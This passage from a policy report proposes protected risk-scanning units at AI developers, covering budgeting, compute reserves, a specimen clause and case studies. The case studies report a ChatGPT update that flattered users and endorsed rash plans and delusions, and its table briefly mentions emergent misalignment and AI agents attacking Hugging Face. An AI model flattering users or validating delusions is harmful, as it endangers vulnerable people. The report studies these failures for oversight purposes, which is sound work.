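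| Fixed-term rotation | Sorting by old headings, because newcomers have not learned them | The unit loses its memory, and members may avoid offending the team they will rejoin |
| Outside members | Sorting by old headings; the host's measures of success | Outsiders need clearance and training, and know the models less well |
| A duty on leaders to answer in writing | Sorting by old headings, because a rejection must state a reason | Leaders spend time on replies, some of them formulaic |
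| Publication rights | Quiet absorption or abolition | Reports may reveal secrets, help wrongdoers or anger the leadership |
| A statutory basis | Absorption or abolition by a new leader | Laws are slow to pass and amend |
| A host outside the organisation | The host's measures of success; reorganisation | The unit loses easy access to models, user data and colleagues |

Nobody appears to have compared these remedies in a controlled way, so the judgements in the table rest on theory and a few cases. Some remedies also depend on each other.

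A direct line gets a warning to the right person but doesn't make that person act, as the Israeli devil's advocate found in September 2023. What the unit reports also matters. In March's simulation, an organization's code of shared beliefs that learns quickly is most useful if the people it learns from have not yet conformed to it. Read loosely, this means a direct line should work best when the unit also chooses some of its topics, because otherwise the chief executive just gets rapid answers to existing questions.

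The unit could keep half its time for its own topics and give the rest to its sponsors, so that it still has allies. March's argument about competition suggests using the free half for several independent projects. Where only the best result matters, these may do better than a single coordinated project, even if their average result is worse. If four researchers each follow a separate lead with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 34 per cent. If finding one danger is enough, a joint project would need a better chance than that to be the wiser choice.

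March's results suggest that the value of rotating staff through a scanning unit depends on who arrives. In his simulation, moderate turnover improved the organization's code when members conformed quickly and harmed it when they conformed slowly. Recruits helped because they were different, and March warned that recruits who already resembled the code would help much less. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends his simulation, also finds that a low level of turnover helps and offsets some of the harm from fast conformity. An AI company that filled its scanning unit with two-year loans from release testing would get the disruption of turnover and little of the benefit. A nurse, a fraud investigator or a youth worker would bring more knowledge of what the company had not considered, though they would know less about models.

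Outside members don't help if the sponsor chooses them for their opinions, as Team B's sponsors largely did. One simple safeguard would be to let two bodies that often disagree, such as a safety institute and a consumer group, each nominate a member.

Of the eight measures, the duty to answer in writing probably achieves the most for the effort. It takes a manager an hour or so for each finding and doesn't require agreement. Company lawyers are likely to oppose it, because a written reply is proof that the company knew of a danger. They may advise staff to raise worries by telephone. A company that adopts the duty should therefore require the unit to put its warnings in writing, and accept the legal risk.

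A unit is hard to close quietly if the public reads its work, but publication also gives an unfriendly leader something to object to, as the Strategic Futures Group's last draft did. A company's unit might publish a yearly list of the topics it examined and the number it passed on, without details that would help an attacker. Outsiders could then see whether the list had started to resemble the company's safety framework.

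Congress cut off the Office of Technology Assessment's funding even though the office had a statutory basis. A statute can also limit a unit to known dangers if it specifies which risks the unit may study. A duty to look for "emerging risks", such as the European Food Safety Authority has, avoids this problem because it doesn't name the risks in advance.

The best argument for an outside host comes from Levinthal and March. If every developer benefits from a discovery but only one pays for it, each will search too little, and a body that several of them support could share the cost. But the developers would still need some exploratory staff of their own. Levinthal and March point out that organisations with some competence in a new field are better at judging its importance. A company without such staff might not understand the outside body's findings.

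None of the eight remedies deals directly with the fear of false alarms. Levinthal and March observe that organisations seem better at removing the penalty for failure than at offering huge rewards for success. An AI company could remove that penalty by basing promotions on how carefully people investigate leads, whether or not the leads turn out to be dangers. It could also tell its staff how many leads the unit closed each year, so that they learn to expect a large number.

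### Does separation make a unit irrelevant?

Most of the remedies partly separate the unit from its host organization. Critics argue that this makes a unit useless because its members stop hearing what the models can do, study dangers that engineers have already fixed, and write reports nobody asked for.

In the working paper *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006) extended March's simulation to test how much distance is best. They removed the code and let people copy each other directly. Each person belongs to a group of seven and holds 100 beliefs, in blocks of five. A block scores five points if all five beliefs are right and nothing otherwise. In each period, for each belief, people adopt the majority view among their higher-scoring contacts with probability 0.3. The researchers replaced a varying share of the links inside groups with random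 links to people in other groups, and ran each arrangement 100 times.

The organisation scored highest in the long run when about 10 per cent of the links crossed between groups. In a group of seven, where each person knows the other six, that means replacing about two of the 21 links. More crossing links made people learn faster but finish with lower scores, because everybody soon believed the same things. When the groups had no contact at all, the average score was close to zero out of 100. When everyone was linked to everyone else, it was about 37. (The text describes an organisation of 280 people and the list of settings gives 1,000, so it is unclear which size produced the results.)

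The critics are therefore right about complete separation. The isolated groups kept their variety of ideas for a long time but made little use of it, because good ideas couldn't spread between groups. *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), a journal article by the same researchers, again found that a moderate number of links between groups worked best. The result held across different levels of problem difficulty, rates of change and staff turnover.

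An experiment with people suggests the same. According to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016), researchers asked groups to develop a virtual remedy for a spreading virus. No group whose members could always see each other's solutions discovered the most complex innovations. Of the partly connected groups, where people saw only the solutions of their own subset, 58 per cent did. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) describes the study in full.

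But the advantage of keeping people apart depends on how they learn from and work with each other. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, note that earlier studies had contradicted one another, and show that well-connected networks do better when members learn by conforming. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models people who can either copy a better solution or work together on a new one. In the model, sparse networks did better when people mostly copied, and dense networks did better when they mostly collaborated.

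A scanning unit should therefore work apart from other teams while it collects and sorts signals. Contact at that stage mainly leads to copying, and members who learn what the cyber team considers important will start to see the same things. Once the unit has a suspected failure to check, it should sit with the engineers who know the model, because they are then working together on something new. In between, a few regular contacts would keep the unit informed, such as one member who attends the release team's weekly meeting. The simulations can't establish how many contacts a real unit needs, and they don't include people who can order others to adopt their views, as some can in a company.

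### Does official dissent become a ritual?

Another objection is that people stop listening to someone whose job is to disagree. CIA managers raised this objection in 1974, and psychologists have since tested it in experiments.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on devil's advocates. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned on the first ballot that two other people also preferred a low amount. A third person, B, either agreed or argued for a high amount. Some participants believed that B held this opinion, while others understood that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both versions because the researchers had programmed them in advance. Each participant then listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted how many were her own and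 how many repeated what others had said.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has led much of this work. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) followed a comparison in which a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more reasons for their original view. It tested whether the effect depended on what people knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. That opinion matched the assigned role in some groups, differed from it in others, and was unknown in the rest. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better on the number and quality of their solutions than groups with any version of the devil's advocate.

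Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied a related weakness, the habit of looking for information that supports a choice one already favours. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start, and others contained a real disagreement. Some groups used the devil's advocate technique. Real disagreement did more to prevent the one-sided search than the technique.

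In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that someone who sincerely disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, and that you can't properly argue with someone who is only pretending to disagree. She also says that a lone challenger frees others to think even when the challenger is wrong, which is a reason to tolerate some false alarms.

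The objection is strong against appointing a devil's advocate for each safety decision, and rotating the role among staff wouldn't help. It is weaker against a scanning unit, if the company chooses members who sincerely doubt its list of dangers and lets them follow those doubts. Such a unit is free to agree with the company. If it reports in March that the company's existing tests cover a suspected problem, readers will have more reason to believe it in June when it reports a gap in them.

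These experiments are limited evidence about organisations because they compared people's thinking on a set problem, while a unit has to hold its readers' attention for years. Sincere dissenters in a company also have careers there, and may become less sincere as they learn which doubts are welcome. Outside members and fixed terms can slow that change but probably not stop it.

### Do embedded staff see more?

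Embedded staff work with the models and users every day, so they may well notice trouble first. Levinthal and March argue that in a tightly connected organisation, a problem in one place quickly becomes visible elsewhere, which helps people detect errors. But so many things change at once that people struggle to work out the cause. In an organisation of separate parts, each part can test its own ideas and diagnose its own problems, but may never hear about trouble in another part.

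A company that wants to discover unlisted risks needs to detect problems and diagnose their causes. If a chatbot's users begin to sleep badly, the support staff will hear about it before anyone in a separate research unit. The cause could be the latest model, a new voice feature or the school holidays, and finding out which requires time away from the support queue and a controlled comparison.

By solving problems as they come up, embedded staff also hide the patterns they are well placed to see. Levinthal and March argue that when junior staff deal with each customer complaint, their managers feel less pressure to change the policy behind it. A support worker who refers 30 distressed users to a helpline has done her job well, but the company still doesn't know that it has 30 distressed users. The pattern can go unnoticed for longer when the support team is better at its job.

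The objection is right that embedded staff see the signs first, and none of the eight remedies fully answers it. Paying those staff to report what they see would address it. If one person on each of 12 product teams spent two hours a week sending odd cases to the scanning unit, including cases the team had already solved, the total would be 24 hours a week, or about three working days. The unit would still need its own people to compare the cases and run the tests.

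A separate unit can also stop exploring on its own. Levinthal and March warn that a new venture set apart from the main business may look exploratory to headquarters while its members are refining one idea. A scanning unit could do the same after its first success. If it discovers that a model encourages delusions, it will have the best tests for delusions and the best contacts among psychiatrists, and colleagues will ask it for help. Within two years it may be working only on delusions. This could happen without outside pressure, and the unit's freedom to choose its own topics would make it easier. The company should therefore move each confirmed danger to another team by a fixed date, along with any member who wants to keep working on it, and fill the empty posts with people who have never worked on the subject.

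## How can money, staff and computing power be protected?

A company that sets up a scanning unit has to write down what it is reserving, how the amount changes as the company grows, and who can take it back. The wording matters because two rules that give a unit the same computing power in the first year can give it amounts that differ 27-fold by the fourth.

### A ceiling that managers may use, or a floor they must meet

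A ceiling limits how much managers may spend on exploration, while a floor obliges them to spend at least a set amount. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) used a ceiling for its Small Grants for Exploratory Research, which ran from 1990 to 2006. Programme officers could fund untested ideas on their own judgement, without external peer review. Applicants usually talked to an officer first and then wrote a few pages. They could ask for up to $200,000 over two years, though most received less. Officers could commit up to 5 per cent of NSF's funds to these grants, but when NSF reviewed the scheme in 2001, they were using about 0.6 per cent. The rest of the allowance stayed in ordinary grants.

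In *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, Wagner and Alexander (2013) report on an evaluation they led for NSF of a scheme that had made 4,972 grants worth $284 million. They interviewed 20 programme managers, surveyed the grant-holders (80 per cent replied) and counted citations and patents. They had expected about 1 per cent of the projects to produce spectacular results, and they linked more than 10 per cent to transformative ones. One grant helped to show that a tiny pore in a membrane could detect a strand of DNA and measure its length, which led to a faster way of reading genes.

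Wagner and Alexander infer from the low spending and high success rate that officers stayed cautious, perhaps because NSF did not reward them for taking risks. They did not test this. Many of the staff they interviewed thought ordinary peer review already allowed sensible risks, which would also explain why few used the alternative. The success rate is weaker evidence than the spending figure. The evaluation had no comparison group, so scientists with ordinary grants might have done as well, and it found its best cases by asking grant-holders and officers which projects had gone well.

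If an AI company sets a ceiling on spending to discover new risks, it should expect its managers to use even less of it than NSF officers did. An NSF officer could share the credit for a good idea, and a bad one cost about as much as a junior researcher's salary. A company manager who funds a search that finds harms faces product delays and difficult discussions.

The NSF scheme also covered urgent work, such as collecting data after a disaster before the data disappeared. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, 220 grants had "Katrina" in their titles, although officers made only about 310 grants in an average year. Wagner and Alexander report that urgent work made up less than 5 per cent of grants in every year, which is hard to reconcile with those titles. Whatever the true share was, an AI company that counts incident response as exploration will probably use up its reserve on incidents.

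NSF has not adopted a minimum budget for transformative research. According to its *Funding Information* page, it has no specific budget target for this research, though it still offers exploratory grants through EAGER, which replaced an earlier scheme.

A guaranteed minimum budget can encourage waste if unspent money expires at the end of the year. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found that US federal agencies spent nearly five times as much on contracts in the last week of the financial year as in an average week. The computing projects they bought that week also got much lower quality ratings. The Justice Department could carry some unused computing money into later years, and its year-end projects were no worse than the rest. A scanning unit that couldn't carry money over might buy surveys it didn't need to use up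 its budget.

The better rule is to set a minimum that the company must make available, let the unit carry forward whatever it doesn't use, and require publication of how much it used. Nobody then has to waste money to obey the rule, and outsiders can see if seven-eighths of the allocation has gone unused. Carry-over needs more thought for computing power, because an idle hour on a chip can't be stored, so the unit would have to receive a claim on later hours.

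### Why 20 per cent can become 0.2 per cent

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and reserves 20 per cent of today's stock for use over the next four years, at 5 units a year. Its total capacity then triples every year. The table compares that reserve with two others that could be mistaken for the same promise.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
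| Total capacity | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20% of today's stock, spread over four years | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| 20% of today's stock, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 5% of current capacity | 5 (5%) | 15 (5%) | 45 (5%) | 135 (5%) | 200 |

The first and last rules give the unit the same amount in the first year, but over four years the last rule gives ten times as much as the first.

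Tripling is a realistic assumption. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), puts the company's computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. An allocation fixed at five per cent of 2023 capacity would have been about half a per cent of 2025 capacity. Its share of actual computing would have fallen further, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

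A fixed allowance of 5 units covers fewer tests as newer models take more to run, because the horizon-scanning team has to test whatever the company is releasing. If each run of the newest model takes nine times as many units by the third year, an allowance that once covered 1,000 trials will cover 111. The same allowance would be enough indefinitely if the team only ever tested the same small model.

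OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team tied the share to an existing stock of computing power in this way, and it had a second weakness. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company dedicated the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work toward the pledge. When a pledge names a subject instead of a team, a company can count existing work that is only loosely related to that subject.

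A budget set as a percentage also needs to specify the total it is a percentage of. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that, during one week in July 2026, Anthropic gave safety work about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development. Safety work received about 12 per cent of the computing power used for the part of that research driven by AI. Anthropic calls both estimates conservative and adds that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. A company that had promised 10 per cent for safety could have met or missed its target that week, depending on which total it used.

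The word "safety" is also too broad. Constantin reported that OpenAI's monitoring added an overhead of 20 per cent. Similar monitoring could use up a general safety reserve before anyone had looked for an unlisted danger. It could use up much of the reserve even if that were a third of research budgets, the share that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked for.

One objection to fixing a share in advance is that nobody knows yet what the unit will need. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) partly answers this with an economic model in which a company divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. Among the constant-share rules tested, committing to a share before the safety technology was known did only slightly worse than choosing one afterwards, unless the safety work also made models more capable. But safety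 research in the model steadily builds knowledge that lowers the danger, whereas a scanning unit can use its share for two years and find nothing. The result is therefore only a weak argument for a scanning reserve.

The sensible way to protect staffing is to promise a number of posts. If salaries rise by 10 per cent a year, a fixed sum that pays ten people today will pay about six after five years. A promise of ten posts at the company's normal pay avoids this, and the commitment doesn't become excessive if the company grows.

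### A share, or a place at the front of the queue

A company could also promise to run the unit's computing jobs before everyone else's. This suits checking suspected failures, because that work comes in bursts.

If a company has 10,000 chips and its unit is entitled to 0.2 per cent of them, the unit has 20 chips. Suppose it receives a complaint about a model's behaviour and needs 8,000 chip-hours to check it. The check would take nearly 17 days on the unit's own chips, but only eight hours if it could borrow 1,000 chips at the front of the queue. The unit would still be within its entitlement, because 20 chips supply about 43,700 chip-hours in a quarter and the check uses less than a fifth of them.

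Priority without a guaranteed amount is weaker than it sounds, because somebody has to decide what counts as urgent, and a product team about to launch will have a good case. OpenAI's Superalignment team had neither. Managers reportedly refused its requests for "flex" capacity, the chips that researchers could request between the company's quarterly computing budgets. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites anonymous people familiar with the team, who said that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had been the only person on it with enough standing to argue successfully for its allocation. OpenAI did not comment. If they are right, the team's supply depended on one man, and he stopped taking part in November 2023, about four months after the pledge.

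The two rules work best together. The unit's share determines how much computing power it can use over a quarter, and its priority determines when. The company should list the only jobs that may go ahead of the unit's, such as those needed to contain an incident. Stopping a long training run halfway is expensive, so the unit may have to wait for the next free chips instead of taking over busy ones.

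### Time of one's own

3M and Google have tried to protect time for self-directed work by offering it to many employees. Since 1948, the manufacturer 3M has let its technical staff spend about 15 per cent of their time on projects they choose. Art Fry, a 3M scientist, used some of this time to turn a colleague's weak adhesive into the Post-it note. Google's founders told investors in 2004 that they encouraged employees to spend 20 per cent of their time on whatever they thought would most benefit the company, and cited Google News and the advertising product AdSense for content among the results.

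Neither company has published how many hours people actually took. In 2013 the news site Quartz reported that Google engineers found the time hard to use, because they needed a manager's approval and the company judged managers on their teams' output. Google replied that the practice was alive and well. Marissa Mayer, a former Google executive, later called it "120% time", because people did their own projects on top of a full job. The rules resemble NSF's ceiling in that people may use the allowance but are put at a disadvantage if they do. The famous products are also a poor guide to how well free time works, since nobody lists the thousands of projects that failed.

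Free time should help people notice harms more than confirm them, since an afternoon a week is enough to follow up an odd complaint but not to diagnose its cause. Unlike Fry, a support engineer who uses her afternoon this way ends up with no product to sell.

The Good Science Project, an American group that studies how governments fund research, draws on Wagner and Alexander's findings to propose a similar change in science. It suggests hiring programme managers whose only job is to award small, fast grants. Every NSF officer was allowed to make exploratory grants, but none had to. Managers with no other duties would have a stronger reason to make them.

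Full-time posts also need a limit on how long staff can be lent to other teams, because a scanning researcher who helps with release testing for one launch will usually be just as useful for the next and could be borrowed again. Ten working days a year is enough for a real emergency.

### Longer money

Some of the best evidence for patient funding comes from American biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. This private funder appoints scientists for about five years, tolerates early failure and lets them choose their projects. Most of their peers relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which typically paid for a specified project over a shorter period and was less forgiving at renewal.

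Hughes picks people who were going to do well anyway, so the researchers compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They weighted the second group to resemble the first and compared how each person's output changed over time. Hughes investigators published about 39 per cent more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96 per cent more papers in the most cited 1 per cent. They also published 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers cited less than the least cited of their own earlier work.

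Failures rose by about as much as the total number of papers, so the share of work that failed may not have changed much. This weakens the usual interpretation that freedom led scientists to take bigger risks, producing more major successes and more failures. Hughes also gave its scientists prestige and generous support, and the study can't separate the effects of those from the effects of long terms and patience. Weighting also can't correct for qualities that the Hughes selectors saw in a candidate but that didn't appear in her record.

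A unit looking for harms can be given the same patience. Its researchers need to be able to spend 18 months on a suspicion that comes to nothing without losing their posts at the next review. But a failed paper costs only the funder some money, while a mistaken warning about a product also takes up other people's time and may keep something useful from its users. The unit also has to speak up early if it finds a severe and fast-moving danger, on weaker evidence than a Hughes scientist, who can wait until a result is ready.

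### Who holds the money

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute can wait for results partly because it is funded by an endowment and does not have to ask anyone for next year's budget. But it spent little on research, relative to what it owned, until after the death of its founder, the aviation magnate Howard Hughes, in 1976. Hughes founded the institute in 1953, gave it his aircraft company and made himself the only trustee, so he controlled it for the rest of his life even though it was legally separate from him. A court appointed a board of trustees in 1984, and the sale of the aircraft company the next year for about $5 billion made the institute one of the world's largest private funders of research.

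A developer could fund a scanning body by committing shares to it, so that the funding grows with the company, as a share of current capacity does. Anthropic plans to do this for a public benefit fund, though that fund is for donations and for help with the effects of AI on jobs, not for risk scanning. The company will commit 5 per cent of its shares, and the board may add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026). The rule for adding shares is ambiguous. If the company's value reaches three times the baseline and each 50 per cent rise builds on the last, it passes two steps (1.5 and 2.25 times the baseline) and the fund could receive 4 per cent more. If each step is half of the original baseline, it passes four steps and the fund could receive 8 per cent more. Anthropic has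 yet to publish the thresholds.

The fund would also be a wholly owned company, and additions to it would depend on the board, so it is closer to an internal reserve than to an endowment. Shares in the host company also lose value when it is in trouble, which is when managers are most tempted to cut corners and the search for new risks may matter most.

A true endowment is expensive. A body that spends 4 per cent of its capital each year needs $125 million to run a team that costs $5 million a year. It would also need a contract for access to models and user data, which the developer could let lapse. For most companies the practical choice is an internal reserve that only the board can reduce, perhaps with a smaller grant for university researchers to study the same questions.

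### Can anyone outside tell whether the company kept its word?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate computing power. The company also plans to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and monitor such figures.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the record could work. A company would log every job on its chips with the hours used, the user, the model and the type of work, then sort the jobs into research on more capable models and everything else. Dean and Larsen want to verify a slowdown in AI development, and they think the simple version is too easy to game for that purpose. They estimate that further measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat.

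An auditor can check a reserve of computing power that belongs to a named team without classifying every job. She needs only the company's total capacity and a list of the jobs the team ran. If the total is wrong by 6 per cent, a reserve of 0.2 per cent is really between about 0.19 and 0.21 per cent, which is too small a difference to matter. The company could still cheat by running other people's work under the team's account, but the team's members would notice if they had to sign the log.

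What the auditor may publish is harder to settle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to a developer. Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help its competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Auditing a scanning reserve requires less disclosure. The auditor should be free to publish a yes-or-no finding and the percentage of the reserve that the unit used, without asking permission.

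### Does protection shelter weak work?

The strongest complaint about ring-fenced money is that it protects bad teams as well as good ones. A unit that can't lose its budget has less reason to drop a pet theory, and an outsider can't easily tell a unit that has searched carefully and found little from one that has barely searched. Senator Grassley made a similar and reasonable complaint about the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment.

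The company should protect the unit's function but be able to replace its people. The head of the unit serves a fixed term, and before it ends, outside reviewers read a random sample of the leads the unit has closed. They check whether the unit investigated each lead far enough to justify closing it, and whether others could reproduce its reported findings. If the work is poor, the company appoints a new head and new staff but leaves the reserve in place. The drawback is that a weak team may last for four or five years. Annual reviews would catch it sooner, but they would also push a good team towards projects that can be finished within a year.

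Outside reviewers have their own biases, and the NSF scheme was created partly out of fear that they would be too cautious. Some funders use reviewers to remove unsound proposals and then draw lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done so for its small Explorer Grants since 2013. Of the 126 applicants who replied to a survey, 63 per cent found a lottery acceptable for those grants and 40 per cent found one acceptable for other kinds. Winners liked it more than losers did. The British Academy began a trial of partial lotteries for small grants in 2022 and reported that a wider range of scholars applied and won. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany let a jury choose some winners and drew others by lot, so the two methods can be compared.

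This evidence mainly shows that applicants tolerate lotteries and that lotteries may widen the field. It doesn't yet show whether lotteries lead to better or worse research than selection by a panel.

A lottery also has advantages for a scanning unit beyond fairness. If the unit draws a few of its leads at random from all those that pass a basic check, neither the sponsor nor the head of the unit chooses them. A few years later, the drawn leads also provide a comparison group for judging the experts' own picks, which the conservation scan lacked. Any lead that looks both severe and fast has to skip the draw, because no unit should leave a possible catastrophe to chance.

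### A specimen clause

The following text is an illustration and not legal drafting. The numbers are there to make it concrete, and a company could defend others.

> Each quarter the Company shall give the Unit at least 0.2 per cent of the computing capacity it uses that quarter, and twelve full-time posts at its normal rates of pay (together, "the reserve"). The Unit may use its computing share in bursts, with priority over all jobs except those needed to contain an incident, and may carry unused amounts forward for three years. The Company may not count testing for risks on its published list, monitoring of models or incident response towards the reserve. No other team may borrow a member of the Unit for more than ten working days a year. The head of the Unit serves one term of five years and chooses the topics of at least half of its work. In the fourth year of each term, reviewers from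 outside the Company shall examine the Unit's work. They may recommend a new head or new staff, but the reserve continues. Only the board may reduce the reserve, by a recorded vote, with published reasons and six months' notice. Each year an outside auditor shall publish whether the Company has kept this clause and how much of the reserve the Unit used.

| Phrase | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "make available ... at least" | Sets a floor without forcing the Unit to spend for the sake of spending |
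| "that the Company uses in that quarter" | Makes the reserve grow with the company, and rules out a share of some past stock |
| "0.2 per cent" | Looks tiny, but 0.2 per cent of 1.9 gigawatts would run roughly 2,000 of today's AI chips, which is plenty for twelve people |
| "twelve full-time posts" | Survives pay rises, and stops the company from offering a slice of many people's time |
| "in bursts, ahead of all jobs except" | Gives the Unit an answer in hours when a complaint looks serious, and names the one exception in advance |
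| "carry unused amounts forward" | Removes the rush at the end of the year; for computing power it means a claim on later hours |
| "do not count towards the reserve" | Keeps work with deadlines from filling the space |
| "more than ten working days" | Allows help in an emergency and makes a permanent loan a breach |
| "one term of five years" | Lets the head annoy people without worrying about reappointment |
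| "at least half of its work" | Leaves the other half for sponsors, who may defend the Unit later |
| "but the reserve continues" | Separates a judgement on the staff from a judgement on whether to search at all |
| "recorded vote, with published reasons" | Cannot stop a determined board, but makes the directors put their names to the decision |
| "how much of the reserve the Unit used" | Exposes a reserve that exists only on paper |

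## Would such a unit have caught recent AI surprises?

A company has little reason to sign such a clause unless the unit would find things its other teams miss. Four surprises from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to test whether it would. Three involved OpenAI's products or internal tests, and the fourth was a discovery by outside researchers.

| Case | Earliest recorded sign | Who held it | What failed | Would a unit have helped? |
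|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update that flattered users, April 2025 | Testers' unease before release | OpenAI's own testers | Acting | Probably, by turning the unease into a measurement |
| Chatbots that reinforced delusions | A psychiatrist's editorial, August 2023 | An outsider; OpenAI's leaders by March 2025 | Noticing, then sorting | More than in the other cases, if it had clinical members |
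| Emergent misalignment, February 2025 | Odd answers from a model trained on flawed code | A small research group | Nothing | Only with luck |
| Agents' attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | A note left by one agent on 12 May | An OpenAI team by late May | Sorting, then acting | Possibly, by connecting two reports |

### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

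OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a model update did well on standard tests and that the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but managers gave more weight to the good results and released the update. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

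OpenAI also says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more worried about the change in tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, says the team responsible for the chatbot's tone called the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI's account suggests that people treated a safety problem as a matter of style, while the *Times* account suggests that managers overruled a clear warning. In both accounts, the concern reached the people deciding whether to release the update.

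A scanning unit could have measured how often the new version of the model endorsed users' bad plans, and OpenAI could have weighed that against the good results. Suppose the unit wrote 1,000 prompts in which a user describes a bad plan, and gave them to the old and new versions. If the old version endorsed 10 per cent of the plans and the new one 20 per cent, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The work would take a few days. OpenAI's release-blocking safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to measure this.

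OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests and letting concerns about behaviour block a release even when those concerns are hard to measure. A company that follows this rule has less need of a scanning unit to catch problems its testers already sense.

### Delusions

The update made an existing problem worse. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, a month before the release, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them.

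An outsider had described the danger 19 months earlier. In August 2023 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, argued in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis*, he had to illustrate the risk with imagined patients because there were no verified cases. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that chatbot users and, more often, their relatives then began writing to him. For a time, their messages may have been one of the better collections of evidence on the subject.

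Other people noticed chatbot-linked delusions in 2025. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes a complaint a woman made to the US Federal Trade Commission in March, after her son had a delusional breakdown. In June the *New York Times* published Kashmir Hill's account of chatbot conversations that sent users "spiraling", which prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. By that summer Østergaard could title his follow-up editorial *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (2025).

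On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.07 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*). With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve responses. On its own tests, the share of psychosis-related answers that followed its rules rose from 27 to 92 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

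A scanning unit could have shortened those 26 months considerably, because the first check was easy to run. Østergaard later ran a version of it for *Chatbots and delusions* (Østergaard, 2025). He opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to be in a state of at least hypomania, a milder form of mania. The chatbot praised his energy, drafted a flirtatious message to a waitress and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency linked to the movements of the planets. He admits that this was one conversation and that he may have steered the chatbot. In late 2023 a unit could have asked clinicians to write 50 such characters and test each one on a chatbot a hundred times.

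That check would have shown that the model encouraged people who seemed unwell, but not that it made anybody ill. Evidence that chatbots cause illness is still thin. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on "AI psychosis", six of them conceptual, and Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, call their proposed mechanism provisional. In central Denmark, psychiatrists who searched patients' notes for mentions of chatbots found 38 people whom chatbot use might have harmed. A unit would therefore have had to argue for a change before anyone could prove harm. That would still have been reasonable, since little is lost when a chatbot declines to confirm that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on somebody.

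The unit would also have had to read the editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. Few machine-learning researchers follow that journal, so a unit whose staff all came from release testing would probably have missed the editorial too.

### Emergent misalignment

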